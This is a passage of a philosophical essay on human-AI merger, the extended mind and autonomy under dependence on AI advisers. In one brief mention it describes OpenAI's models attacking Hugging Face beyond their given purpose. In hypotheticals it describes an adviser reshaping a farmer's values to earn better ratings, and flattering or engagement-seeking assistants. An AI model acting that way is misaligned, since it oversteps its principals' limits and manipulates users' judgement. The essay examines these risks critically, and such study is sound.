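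The famous estimate is rough. The rates in Zheng and Meister's own survey range from about 5 bits per second to about 50, with reading between 28 and 45. The survey also includes a figure of 39 for speech, three times the one in the table above, from a study that measured the information in speech differently. At 50 bits per second, eight hours would come to 180 kilobytes. This is five times what the estimate gives but still tiny compared with what computers exchange, so the exact figure matters little to the argument about merger.

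Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist whom Zimmer interviewed, objected that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a stumble. He said including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". But he found the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight", and conscious thought is what Musk wants to speed up.

Jiang raises a more serious doubt, which is that the brain might contain a faster, untapped stream of plans or meanings, since every measurement comes from people using their natural bodies. The size of this stream is unknown, but Jiang gives some reasons for thinking it small. Someone solving a Rubik's Cube makes only a few choices a second, and trained movements, touch and the cube's mechanism do the rest. Mammal brains have also grown several thousandfold in volume over evolution while their rhythms have hardly changed, perhaps because those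 rhythms are tied to the speed of muscles. A brain that evolved to steer a body may have had no use for plans that ran thousands of times faster than the body could act.

Matt Angle works for Paradromics, which makes brain implants, so he has a stake in whether such devices are useful. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he accepts that people perform tasks at less than about 50 bits per second but denies that this makes powerful interfaces pointless. He argues that an implant has to record in detail to find the few bits that matter, just as a camera needs many pixels to read a short number plate. He also imagines a fairground game in which players see a picture and throw a ball into the left hoop for a cat or the right hoop for a dog. Each picture requires only one bit, and a paralysed player could say "left" and let a robot throw, but most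 of the fun would be gone. These points support implants for patients and merger for the sake of richer experience. They don't support Musk's argument, because a richer experience of throwing would not make anyone decide faster.

A better interface can transform the life of someone who cannot move or speak, because the interface is what limits them. For most other people, the evidence suggests that the main limit is the brain.

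### A small part of a large system

If the human half of a merged pair cannot think much faster, any large gain in speed must come from the AI half. Suppose a building file in the rebuilt planning office has 5,000 entries of 10 bits each. At 10 bits per second, a clerk would need about 83 minutes to take it in, so she could get through fewer than six files in a working day. An implant that delivered the whole file to her brain instantly would not help her absorb it any sooner. If she and the AI together decide hundreds of files a day, the AI must be doing nearly all the thinking. She would survive the merger, but perhaps only as a minor part of something that would make much the same decisions without her.

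Kurzweil and Altman both expect the change to be gradual, and their defenders can argue that a person who changes a little at a time remains the same person, just as a child does when she grows up and comes to think quite differently. But she could still lose control. If a founder owns a whole company and sells 1% of it every year, no single sale changes much and she is the same woman throughout, but after 51 years the other owners can outvote her. Altman remarked that gradual processes are hard to notice. This makes a slow merger more dangerous in one respect, because there may be no moment when people think of refusing.

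The founder could have kept full control of the company, even with a 1% stake, by selling only non-voting shares. By the same reasoning, a person's control within a merged system depends on her position in it, whatever her share of the computing. Zheng and Meister's figures support the idea that a small, slow part can direct a large, fast one. They estimate that human senses take in about a billion bits per second, of which an "inner" brain uses about ten, or a hundred-millionth, to steer behaviour. Yet few people would consider that inner brain a minor part of themselves.

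The comparison is weaker where the two halves have different owners. The parts of the brain that filter what a woman sees share her body and die with her, so they have no separate interest in misleading her, but the company that supplies an AI system has interests of its own. If its software chooses which two options she sees, she may make every decision and still do what the company wants. Making the decisions gives her control only if she can ask for what the software left out and can actually stop something by refusing.

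The demand for speed also makes that position harder to maintain. Jiang argues that a signal read from someone's brain becomes her own statement only when she selects, recognises and authorises it. A word may be active in the brain because she is about to say it or because she has just decided not to. Software that predicts her choices can save time by asking her to confirm fewer of them. As it improves, her confirmation becomes the slowest step left, and an employer competing with others has a reason to remove it. Angle similarly objects that AI "copilots" that take over most of a paralysed person's movements turn the driver into a passenger.

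A person's place in the decision process therefore matters more than the bandwidth of their connection to the AI, and securing that place doesn't require surgery. A council could secure it for a clerk who uses an ordinary keyboard by issuing no permit without her consent and giving her enough time to refuse.

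## The view that AI extends people without absorbing them

Musk and Altman treat people and machines as separate things that might one day merge. Some philosophers think that human minds have always consisted partly of tools, from fingers used for counting to writing, maps and calculators. If these philosophers are right, working closely with AI continues an old habit, and a machine can become part of a person without absorbing them.

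### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape 90 degrees mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Rotating it on the screen takes about 300, including about 200 to select the button. Players often rotate a shape on the screen to find out whether it fits, so pressing the button is part of working out the answer. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. They think the implant's work would clearly count as thinking, and they find no relevant difference between the implant and the button except their location.

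According to what philosophers call the parity principle, a process outside the head is part of thinking if people would readily call it thinking had it happened inside. This weakens the case for surgically implanting machines, because a machine on a desk that does the same job as one inside someone's skull is just as much a part of her thinking.

Clark and Chalmers extend the argument from thinking to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry plays the same role for him as memory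 does for Inga.

If Otto believes only that the notebook contains the address, then every explanation of what he does needs an extra step, as if Inga first had to consult her beliefs about her own memory. Somebody could steal the notebook, but a surgeon could also damage Inga's brain. It also doesn't matter that the notebook is slower. Clark and Chalmers imagine a friend, Lucy, whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain but who still knows where the museum is. On this account, the low bandwidth that worries Musk doesn't stop a device from being part of someone's mind.

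Not everything that people use counts. Clark and Chalmers pick out four features of Otto's case:

- **Constancy:** he rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
- **Easy access:** he can get at the information without difficulty.
- **Automatic endorsement:** he believes what he reads in it.
- **Past endorsement:** each entry is there because he once consciously accepted it.

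Clark and Chalmers consider it debatable whether a belief must have been consciously endorsed in the past, since people may acquire some beliefs without noticing. In 1998 they expected the internet to fail several of their criteria for belief, except for someone unusually trusting and reliant on computers, a description that fits many more people now.

Critics reply that a tool can support thinking without being part of it, as good shoes support a runner. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) points out that the practical consequences don't depend on who is right. Someone who reasons with a system every day loses something when it changes or disappears, whether the system was part of her mind or only supported it.

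### From the notebook to generative AI

Clark applied the theory to generative AI in a 2025 article, *Extending Minds with Generative AI*. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), he argues that AI systems can in principle be part of an extended mind, and that people therefore need "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning habits that ensure the thinking they hand over improves rather than degrades their own. In an interview that Downes quotes, Clark expects people to get used to extending their minds with more personalised AI, but says outside information counts only if it is properly integrated with what the brain knows. He also told New Scientist that handing over one mental task can lead to handing over more. He considers this neither good nor bad in itself, but he worries about what happens to people if the services become unavailable.

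An AI assistant on a phone can readily meet the conditions of constancy and easy access, but automatic endorsement is harder to meet. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that people should not accept a language model's answers automatically, and that doing so is the main way teams of people and AI go wrong. A well-used model is therefore "consulted, not extended". This is awkward for the theory, because an assistant would become part of someone's mind only if she used it badly, by accepting its answers automatically.

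One response is to relax the conditions. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* prefers the concept of an "AI extender", which José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold introduced in 2019 and which doesn't require automatic endorsement. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) describes a second wave of extended-mind theorists who think that a tool can complement the brain without working like any part of it, and that integration comes in degrees. By their standard, a clerk who questions a system's draft and gets useful answers may be more closely integrated with the system than one who signs whatever it produces. This seems a better description of good work with AI, but it gives up some of the original argument. Otto's case was convincing because his notebook worked so much like a memory.

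### The abacus and the satellite navigator

Even a tool that is part of someone's mind can leave her helpless without it. In *Will A.I. Harm Us?* (Nautilus, 2016), David Krakauer, the president of the Santa Fe Institute, sorts tools by what people can still do when the tools are gone. He calls the abacus complementary because expert users learn to picture the beads and can then work without it. He also counts maps and slide rules as complementary. Competitive tools, such as calculators and satellite navigation, amplify people's abilities only while they are in use. Without them, people are "no better than when we started".

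In a 2016 article for IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of new technology, John Danaher tries to make these definitions more precise. An abacus user can see each step of the method and learn to reproduce it in her head. A calculator also follows a method, but the user can't see it, so someone may multiply 1,237 by 456 on a calculator every day for a year and be no closer to doing it alone.

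Krakauer put machine-learning systems among the competitive tools, partly because he feared that recommender systems would weaken people's ability to explore options and judge for themselves. Modern assistants are harder to classify because they can explain things. People can't learn to run a language model in their heads, but they can learn particular skills from one. A clerk in the planning office might write her own refusal, ask the AI to find its weak points and then rewrite it. After a year of this, she would probably write better refusals without help. A colleague who had the same software write his refusals and then signed them would not learn to write better ones himself.

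*Doom Researching* describes a similar range among researchers. One uses AI to find a reference or convert a unit but makes the judgements herself. Another has it summarise papers she would otherwise have read. At the far end, a researcher lets AI decide which questions matter and what to conclude.

So the answer depends on whether the user attempts the work herself and whether the assistant shows a method she can follow. It also depends on time, which the employer often controls. The rebuilt office has three days to decide an application, so no clerk can practise on files she couldn't finish by hand in that time. Since most people open an assistant to get something finished, it is likely to be a competitive tool unless someone arranges otherwise. How much skill people lose this way is an empirical question.

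Competitive tools are often worth having, and the theory of the extended mind does not count against them. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, imagine Inga using a notebook although she also remembers the address. They find little reason to think that her memory of it affects whether the notebook extends her mind. By the same reasoning, it doesn't matter that Otto has no other way to get the address. The theory thus allows a driver's satellite navigator to be part of her mind even if she could not find her own street without it. Anyone who worries about dependence therefore needs Krakauer's distinction as well.

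### Hoffman's superagency and Noller's extended agency

*Superagency* (January 2025), by LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the journalist Greg Beato, makes the optimistic case for a general audience. Hoffman told Fortune (2025) that fears of killer robots, lost jobs and lost privacy are all about human agency. According to Every's *How to Prepare for AGI According to Reid Hoffman*, he argues that writing, printing and the telephone each caused mass fear, but that new technology tends to enhance agency.

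In an interview with Fast Company Middle East, Hoffman compared AI with the car and the phone, which gave people "superpowers" of movement and communication. When millions of people gain such a power at once, each also benefits from what the others can do, an effect Hoffman calls superagency. For example, a patient benefits from her doctor's car as well as her own.

The history does show that widespread fear is weak evidence of harm. But Hoffman's definition of agency covers both making choices and configuring one's environment, and a technology can help with the first while hindering the second. Cars let drivers go where they liked, but they also brought the changes to daily life that, as Winner observed, nobody had voted for. Hoffman's list of feared technologies includes the power loom, which made cloth cheap but ruined many hand-loom weavers, who had been right to fear it. An AI system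 can also make decisions for its owner, which a loom or a telephone could not. Next Big Idea Club's *What Could Possibly Go Right?* mentions that Hoffman invested early in OpenAI and sits on Microsoft's board. He has a financial interest in public confidence in AI, which is a reason to check his argument but not to dismiss it.

Noller (2024) argues in *Extended human agency* that AI extends human action. He denies that AI is merely a tool or that it resembles a person, and he rejects Kurzweil's prediction that it will merge with human intelligence. He points out that people produced the texts and other data from which AI systems learn. In his view, an AI system may pursue a purpose intelligently, but the purpose has to come from people, who can set their own. Noller accepts that improper use can restrict agency, and that badly integrated AI can make people dependent on privileged experts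 and institutions.

This view explains how delegation can extend a person's agency. If an architect sets out what a building is for and AI finds forty ways to arrange the rooms, she achieves more of what she wanted. But the purposes may belong to someone other than the user. If a supplier designs an assistant to keep subscribers talking, the assistant extends the supplier's agency through them. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models also suggests that people's purposes don't control everything an AI system does. Noller could reply that the models were carrying out a task people had given them, but this explains only where the task came from.

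### A notebook with an owner

An AI assistant may adapt to its user and try to persuade them, and it usually belongs to a company with its own interests. None of this is true of Otto's notebook, so critics can fairly say that a theory built around a notebook shows little about such an assistant.

*The ethics of extension* (Stronge, 2026) focuses on ownership. Chalmers wrote that if a phone is part of its user, stealing it is closer to assault than to theft. Stronge, who heads the research organisation Autonomy Institute, replies that Clark and Chalmers overlook the companies that decide what the phone does. If a phone is part of its user's mind, a user with a two-year contract is renting part of her mind, and that part shows her adverts.

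None of the four conditions requires Otto to own his notebook, so a rented one could still extend his mind. Clark and Chalmers even suggest that some of a person's beliefs might be held by a spouse, secretary or accountant, all of whom have interests of their own. But an accountant owes duties to her client, and the theory doesn't require a supplier to owe any to the user. A supplier can also undermine constancy and easy access by raising the price, withdrawing a model or replacing it overnight. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* argues that the more a user loses from such disruption, the stronger the company's justification must be. Clark and Chalmers had already suggested that interfering with someone's environment might sometimes be as serious as interfering with her person. A duty to warn users of an update and let them keep the old version for a while is much easier to justify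 than calling every update an assault.

Adaptation by itself is no obstacle, since human memory also changes with use. The condition that causes difficulty is past endorsement. Otto accepted each entry before he wrote it down, whereas an assistant produces sentences that its user has never considered. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) argues that generative AI, unlike a notebook, can become part of how a person forms an intention. Someone who begins a letter of complaint and accepts the next three suggested sentences may end up making a demand she had not planned. Clark and Chalmers could drop past endorsement, which they already doubted. But they also left open whether Otto would believe entries that somebody else had planted in his notebook, and the same question applies whenever an assistant revises its own notes about its user.

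Persuasion causes the most trouble for this view. A notebook can mislead its owner. Clark and Chalmers imagine a second Otto who wrote down 51st Street by mistake and walks there, but nobody planned his error or gains from it. A persuasive system can influence trust itself. A user may come to accept its answers automatically because they have been right for years or because they flatter her, and either reason satisfies the condition of automatic acceptance. A skilled manipulator could satisfy it better than an honest adviser who kept telling her to check. The condition is supposed to show that a device belongs to a person, but it also fits a person whom the device controls.

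Defenders can reply that Clark and Chalmers were explaining what minds are made of, not which additions are good. Brains contain false memories and compulsions too, and people try to treat these without concluding that they should rely less on their brains. Stronge therefore takes technological integration as given and asks what form it should take. He proposes public funding, open standards, cooperative ownership, democratic oversight of design and limits on features that capture attention. He also quotes the philosopher Seth Lazar, who imagines AI systems that run on people's own devices, are fully under their users' control, and stand between those users and the large platforms.

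Hoffman and Beato are more relaxed about private ownership. According to the book-summary service Shortform, they use "private commons" to mean a privately run platform that becomes more valuable to everyone as more people contribute, as LinkedIn did. They may well be right about the benefits, but LinkedIn's members don't decide how it works.

Running AI on one's own device would solve part of the ownership problem, since no supplier could alter or withdraw it remotely, but the company that trained the model would still have shaped its habits. Public ownership replaces a company's interests with a government's, and a citizen who thinks with the help of a state system might find it harder to oppose the state. Neither arrangement prevents flattery, which depends on how the assistant is designed. An assistant could show its user what it has stored about her and ask before changing it, which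 would restore something like past endorsement. It could also give its reasons and point out where it is likely to be wrong. She would then endorse its answers less automatically, so the assistant would be less a part of her mind by the 1998 conditions. Defenders should accept that result, because they want to protect her judgement.

### Who extends whom

In 2008 Clark wrote that cognition is "organism centered even when it is not organism bound". In the same passage, quoted in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, he calls the organism the core and "currently the most active element" of the extended system. "Currently" implies that this could change, and if the brain is at the centre because it does the most, a machine that does more could take its place.

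*Extended Cognition and the Internet* then challenges Clark's assumption. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* develops the alternative, "human-extended machine cognition", in which the machine is at the centre and people supply abilities it lacks. The parity principle seems to permit this, since if a machine can be part of a person's thinking, a person can presumably be part of a machine's.

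Smart and colleagues suggest a way to tell the two cases apart. They built "Digital Andy", a language model that answers questions about Clark's philosophy using 58 of his publications, nearly a million words. They conclude that it is not an extended system, although it resembles Otto with his notebook. Otto opens his notebook himself, whereas a separate program searched the publications and supplied the passages to the model.

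By that test, a planning clerk who consults an AI adviser when she is stuck extends her own mind. In the rebuilt office, the software works through the files and refers unusual ones to a clerk, so she is closer to being its notebook. Schneider (2024) thinks something similar is happening on a larger scale, with many people becoming nodes in a global brain network.

Clark in 2008 and Noller both keep the person at the centre of the system, either as its most active part or as the source of its purposes. Supporters of merger can accept the person losing that place. Licklider conceded that machines might one day dominate thinking. *Instrumental succession* describes AI as already built from human thought and argues for actively pursuing a merger with it. It suggests that future hybrids might have almost any combination of traits, so little would guarantee that the biological part still led.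 If the software in a town planning office began requesting input from the clerks more often than they requested it from the software, someone who holds that AI should extend people would have a reason to object. A supporter of merger could accept the change if the office as a whole planned the town better.

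## Whether a dependent person can still be autonomous

Someone who objects to that change must think the clerks lose something valuable, usually called autonomy, when the software takes the lead, even if the town gets better plans. But everyone depends on doctors, colleagues and maps, and few people think this stops them from governing their own lives. Cavalli's *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI* quotes the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, who thought it a "philosophical fantasy" that an autonomous person would be free of every outside influence. The dispute is therefore about which kinds of dependence are compatible with autonomy.

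### Four accounts

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1971) observed that people have desires about their desires. A man may want to concentrate on his work, and also want that desire, rather than his desire to go out, to decide what he does. Frankfurt called this second desire a second-order volition. He called a creature with no such volitions a "wanton". A wanton may reason cleverly about how to get what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires it acts on.

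Frankfurt illustrated the idea with drug addicts who have the same irresistible craving. One hates it and takes the drug against his will. Another is delighted with it and would try to revive it if it faded. This willing addict does not have a free will, because he would act on the craving whether or not he wanted to have it. But Frankfurt held that he takes the drug of his own free will, because he has made the craving his own. The essay is about free will and responsibility, but later writers developed it into an account of autonomy in which people govern themselves when they act from motives they endorse.

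Gerald Dworkin agreed that an autonomous person identifies with her motives, but added in *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981) that she must come to do so in the right way. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Autonomy, ethical*, this requirement rules out manipulation, coercion and unacceptable social conditioning, but these are difficult to define.

In *Autonomy and Personal History*, John Christman (1991) makes the history of a person's values central to autonomy. Because nobody is self-made, he does not disqualify a value merely for coming from outside. On his account, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to how it was developing. Her reflection at the time must also have been uninhibited, minimally rational and free of self-deception.

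A third account holds that autonomy depends on more than a person's psychology. In *Personal Autonomy in Society*, Oshana (2006) argues that someone can have full command of her motives and still lack command of her life, as a contented slave does, because autonomy consists partly in her relations to other people. *Relational Autonomy* (2000), a collection edited by Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, uses its title as the name for a family of views that begin from people's social ties, not all of which go as far as Oshana's.

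The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* explains that freedom generally concerns the ability to act, whereas autonomy concerns whether the desires behind the action are independent and authentic. In *Republicanism* (1997), the Irish political philosopher Philip Pettit argued that people are unfree whenever someone else has the power to interfere in their choices at will, even if that power is never used. On this view, a slave whose kindly master lets him do whatever he likes is still unfree, because the master could change his mind.

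### A farmer and her adviser

Suppose a farmer asks an AI system what to sow, when to borrow and whether to sell a field. A cooperative of local farmers runs the system, and only a vote of its members can change it. In the first case she can check the advice against soil tests and her own records, and she sometimes overrules it. Each of the other cases differs from this one in one respect.

In the second case, the system now draws on satellite images and millions of readings from other farms. Its advice is as good as ever, but she can no longer check it.

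In the third case she can check the advice, but ten years of conversation with the system have changed what she wants from a farm. She used to care about her hedgerows and about leaving the land to her niece. Now she cares about high yields and peace of mind, and she thinks the system is excellent by those standards. Nobody in the cooperative planned this, but the system had learned that farmers with simple goals give it better ratings.

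In the fourth case, her values are her own and she can check the advice, but a company has bought the system. The company has served her well for years and she is content. But without asking anybody, it could cut her off the week before harvest or make the system favour one brand of seed, and she could no longer run the farm alone.

| Account | She can check the advice | She cannot check it | The AI has shaped her values | The provider can change it at will |
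|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement (Frankfurt) | Autonomous | Autonomous, if she wants to follow it | Autonomous, if she endorses her new desires | Autonomous |
| Endorsement reached in the right way (Dworkin) | Autonomous | Autonomous, unless something manipulated her trust | Not autonomous, if the shaping got round her reflection | Autonomous |
| History (Christman) | Autonomous | Autonomous, if she would accept how her trust arose | Autonomous only if she would not have resisted | Autonomous |
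| Social relations (Oshana) | Autonomous | Autonomous, if she has somewhere else to turn | Doubtful | Not autonomous |
| No arbitrary power (Pettit) | Free | Free, while the members control it | Unclear, since nobody directed the change | Unfree |

These verdicts apply the theories to cases that their authors did not discuss, and a follower of any of them might adjust an entry.

### Advice she cannot check

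On all of these accounts, losing the ability to check the advice does little harm to the farmer's autonomy. Frankfurt mentions in a footnote someone who admires another person so much that he wants to be moved by the same desires, without knowing what they are. Frankfurt treats this as a possible exception to his theory and does not pursue it. But the farmer doesn't need to admire the system in that way. She can want good harvests for her own reasons and follow whoever or whatever is best at producing them.

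Garnett, in *Ghost-Written Lives*, explains why such trust is usually harmless. A patient who does what his doctor recommends is following her judgement about his health, not her wishes. Garnett imagines a doctor who recommends medicine X and is then called away from her desk. The patient reads an email open on her screen and learns that she has a grudge against him and wants X to harm him, although she judges medicine Y best for his condition. If he still trusts her expertise, he will take Y.

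The patient can tell the doctor's judgement apart from her wishes only because he happened to see the email. The farmer in the second case has no such evidence. If a seed company had paid someone to bias the system, she would be carrying out the company's wishes while believing she was following the system's judgement. Checking matters because it can reveal this kind of interference. Someone else could check for her, perhaps an agronomist hired by the cooperative, and relying on him would not make her less autonomous.

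### Values the adviser has shaped

The accounts disagree most about the third case. Sharma and colleagues describe distorted value judgements as one of the three parts of situational disempowerment, but the philosophers disagree about whether the farmer's new values are distorted or merely new.

Frankfurt discusses a case close to the farmer's in another footnote, where he supposes that someone has deliberately made a man into a willing addict. He concludes that the man and the person who addicted him may both be fully responsible when the man takes the drug, just as two people who each flick a switch for the same light are both fully responsible for turning it on. So on his view, a desire can be the farmer's own even if a machine put it there, provided she now wants it to guide her.

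The obvious objection is that the system has shaped the endorsement as well as the desire. If a desire becomes hers because she approves of it through a higher desire, something must make the higher desire hers too, which starts an infinite regress. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes two replies. Structural theorists such as Frankfurt look for something in the person's present state that ends the regress. For Frankfurt, this is a decisive commitment, which leaves no further question about whether the desire is hers. Procedural theorists such as Dworkin and Christman ask how the person came to approve. The structural reply doesn't help much here, because the farmer's commitment is already decisive.

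Some evidence also suggests that people are poor judges of their own approval. Cavalli describes an experiment at Lund University in which participants looked at photographs of faces and chose the more attractive ones. The experimenters then handed them a photograph they had not chosen. Most failed to notice and went on to explain why they had preferred it. People may well hold their deeper values more firmly than a preference between strangers' faces. Still, if the farmer gives good reasons for preferring yield to hedgerows, that is only weak evidence that she arrived at the preference by herself.

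How a person came to hold her values therefore seems to matter. A neighbour might hold exactly the same opinions but have reached them by keeping accounts, losing a crop and arguing with her family. Most people would say that the neighbour's values are more her own. Frankfurt's theory cannot support that judgement, because the two women are now alike. *Autonomous by default* (Quante 2012) recounts how this sort of problem led Christman to add a historical condition to his theories.

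But the historical test is hard to apply to slow change. The farmer never faced a step large enough to resist. If someone had shown her all ten years at the start, she might have been appalled, yet she approves when she looks back. The test's result therefore depends on when we ask her, and by the end she is answering as someone the system has trained. It seems fairer to ask at several points along the way, when she still held most of her old values but could already see where the conversations were leading. A system that never let her see this would fail the test at every point.

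Vice (1999) argues in *Personal Autonomy* that people can meet both of Dworkin's conditions, identification and independence, without being autonomous. Some relational philosophers also consider the content of a person's values. On their view, a woman who thinks herself less important than her husband lacks autonomy because her belief is false. Garnett objects that this changes the subject, since a country that governs itself badly still governs itself. By the same reasoning, the farmer may be wrong to neglect her hedgerows without anyone else ruling her.

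Garnett also points out that theories of the true self have trouble with such cases because people can identify deeply with almost anything, including their own subservience. Any set of values could therefore belong to someone's true self, which he calls the problem of the plastic self. An adaptive assistant makes the problem worse because it can quickly shape one person's values, something upbringing and custom used to do slowly for many people. Counting the assistant as part of the farmer, as a believer in the extended mind might, would settle little. She would then have shaped herself, but without noticing that part of her doing it.

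None of this requires an AI system to leave its users' desires alone. *Human autonomy with AI in the loop* argues that recommender systems can strengthen people's self-control by filtering information, but can also act as a remote control that narrows what people can do. If the farmer had asked the system to help her worry less, and it had done so openly, the result could count as her own under all the accounts.

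### Power that nobody uses

On Frankfurt's, Dworkin's and Christman's accounts, the farmer in the fourth case is still autonomous, because the company has not interfered with her values or her reasoning. Frankfurt wrote that someone might lose his freedom of action without knowing it and still have a will as free as before. He would have accepted that such a person has lost something, but not the freedom of his will.

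Pettit considers the company's good behaviour irrelevant. The farmer can farm only as long as the company allows it, and if she knows this she has reasons to flatter it, to avoid complaining and to sell to its friends. Oshana reaches the same verdict because, as Garnett notes, she follows Pettit in requiring security against other people's arbitrary interference.

One difficulty is that this seems to describe everyone. A city household depends on companies for its water, electricity and food, and could not manage for long without them. If all these people lack autonomy, calling someone autonomous may no longer make a useful distinction. Humphries (2025), in *Defending Relational Autonomy*, accepts that on accounts like Oshana's many of us are less autonomous than we thought, and argues that this is "a problem for the world rather than the theory".

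He may be right, but a defender need not concede so much. In many countries an electricity company must give notice and reasons before it disconnects a household, a regulator can fine it, and the household can often change supplier. Pettit objects to power that its holder can use at will, so he can accept deep dependence on a company that others can restrain. The farmer's problem in the fourth case is that the company faces no such restraints.

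Baumann (2008) proposes that a theory of autonomy should fit the facts about people's social lives and describe a condition worth having. By that standard each account captures something, since it is worth having values one would not disown on learning where they came from, and worth not living at another's mercy. Cavalli suggests placing autonomy on a spectrum from 0 (complete determination) to 1 (self-determination), varying with the person and the surroundings. It makes sense to treat autonomy as a matter of degree, but a single number would hide the disagreement between the accounts, because the contented farmer in the fourth case might score close to 1 for her values and close to 0 for her security.

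### Giving autonomy up

Perhaps a dependent person is still autonomous if she knowingly chose to be dependent. In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill considered an extreme case, whether someone may sell himself into slavery. Mill generally opposed interfering with choices that affect only the chooser, but he thought the law was right not to enforce such a sale, because "it is not freedom, to be allowed to alienate his freedom". He argued that we leave people's choices alone for the sake of their liberty, and a man who sells himself gives up all future use of that liberty in a single act.

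This argument is about which contracts to enforce, and does not show that the man lacked autonomy when he signed. Garnett says that someone who believes she ought to sell herself into servitude tomorrow may not govern herself for long, but that this is no reason to doubt she governs herself today.

Garnett's example is a soldier who has always dreamt of serving her country. She enlists freely in wartime and then cannot leave, because the army shoots deserters. He describes people in her position as "autonomously nonautonomous". She has what he calls second-order autonomy, because she chose this kind of life, but little first-order autonomy within it.

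Garnett gives the same verdict on the Deferential Wife, an example the philosopher Thomas Hill introduced in 1973. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his job, and is glad and proud to serve him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* lists her among its "hard cases", on which feminists disagree. Garnett stipulates that nobody forces her. She treats whatever her husband wants as a weighty reason to act. A robber's victim treats the robber's wishes the same way, but only because of a threat. Garnett therefore thinks the wife lives under another person's rule, even though she chose it and could stop. He compares her life to a ghost-written book, which is only partly the work of the person named on the cover.

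He takes care not to condemn devotion. A daughter who takes in her elderly father because it would be best for him is acting from love. If she does it only because he wants it, knowing he would be better off in a care home, she is deferring to him. The farmer who follows a system because it is usually right about wheat is not deferring in this sense either. She would be deferring if she did what the provider wanted only because the provider wanted it.

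*Relational Autonomy and Practical Authority* offers a stronger defence of voluntary surrender. It argues that people's authority over their own choices must include the ability to share it with others. Someone who could never make a binding promise, appoint an agent or commit herself to a partner would have less control over her life. Forbidding people to hand decisions to an AI system in order to protect their autonomy would overrule their own judgement. They may also have good reasons to hand decisions over. For example, a woman who knows that she gambles when she is lonely might sensibly give a system control of her savings and tell it to refuse her instructions at night.

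The best reply is that surrendering to an AI service can differ importantly from enlisting. A soldier has a fair idea of what armies do, and her service normally ends, whereas a customer agrees to the system as it is today and receives whatever the provider releases next. After five years of taking orders, a soldier can usually still judge whether to enlist again, but a person whose AI adviser has reshaped her values would judge it by those new values. And if a whole society makes this choice, its children will grow up under an arrangement they never agreed to.

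Mill cited Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that contracts for personal services should bind people only for a limited time, though Mill thought the matter was less simple. Such a limit would suit the savings account well. The woman could hand over control for a year at a time, then manage alone for a while before deciding whether to depend on the system again.

### Whether the whole could be worth it

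Hochberg took comfort from earlier biological transitions, but human groups support the argument from the value of the whole better than cells do. People often give up some self-direction for something larger and count its success as their own. Members of a choir, for example, follow the conductor's tempo, and few would rather sing alone. Suppose a society run largely by AI cured most diseases and ended war, and people loved living in it. Someone who rejected it for the sake of autonomy would be asking others to die of those diseases. Oshana herself accepts that other considerations can sometimes outweigh the commitment to autonomy.

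But the benefit has to be a benefit to someone. A choir's performance is good because the singers enjoy it and an audience hears it. If the larger whole has no experiences, its stability and output matter only for what they do for beings that do. The cure for disease then counts because patients recover, and the choice is between people's health and their autonomy, with no separate benefit to the whole to consider. If the whole did have experiences, its flourishing would be a real good, but the benefit would go to a different being from the people who gave up autonomy for it.

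People could also lose more than choices. If a system satisfied desires so smoothly that people stopped caring which ones they acted on, they would become contented wantons and, by Frankfurt's definition, no longer be persons. P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* contrasts ordinary relationships, in which people resent, thank and forgive one another, with an "objective attitude" of seeing someone as a matter for "management, treatment, and control". A doctor or parent may need that attitude at times, but Strawson did not think human beings could live by it alone. A system that kept everyone healthy by managing them might never treat anyone as a person to argue with. Santa Clara University's *How AI Threatens Human Freedom* calls a life in the care of AI "nannies" pleasant but undignified, and Strawson's contrast gives some content to that otherwise empty complaint.

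So a large enough gain can make it reasonable to give up some autonomy, particularly when the people who give it up are the ones who benefit and have agreed to it. Often, though, people could have the same benefit without losing autonomy. The farmer's harvest would be no smaller if the company had to give her a year's notice. The rebuilt planning office does face a trade-off, since permits arrive in three days partly because nobody reads the files. A council that wanted clerks to use their judgement again would have to decide how much longer permits could take.

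### Masters and systems

Marx's day labourer, who ploughs as before under a new master, is only formally subsumed. Pettit and Oshana would already object if the master can dismiss him at will and he has nowhere else to go. Frankfurt would not, provided the man were content with the motives that keep him there. Real subsumption makes the worker's position worse by Pettit's and Oshana's standards, because a person who can no longer work in the old way finds it harder to refuse. Dworkin and Christman would object when the rebuilt work also shapes the people who do it. A clerk who trained in the new office may never have encountered another idea of good planning. The same may have been true of clerks in the old office, so the test is whether she can examine what the office taught her, and with what help.

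Pettit held that only an agent can dominate, whether a person or a body such as a company, and that a system or network cannot. Garnett's definition of deference likewise requires someone whose wishes the deferential person follows. Both accounts therefore fit subsumption under an owner who could change the system but prefers not to, but not the case that Ellul and Haff had in mind, in which nobody could change the system's direction. Such a system might leave everyone inside it without influence, yet on Pettit's theory nobody would dominate them. Oshana can still object if they have no acceptable way to live outside the system, and Christman can object if it forms their values while hiding how it does so. Frankfurt could object only where people acted from desires they rejected, as when someone cannot stop looking at her phone but wishes she could.

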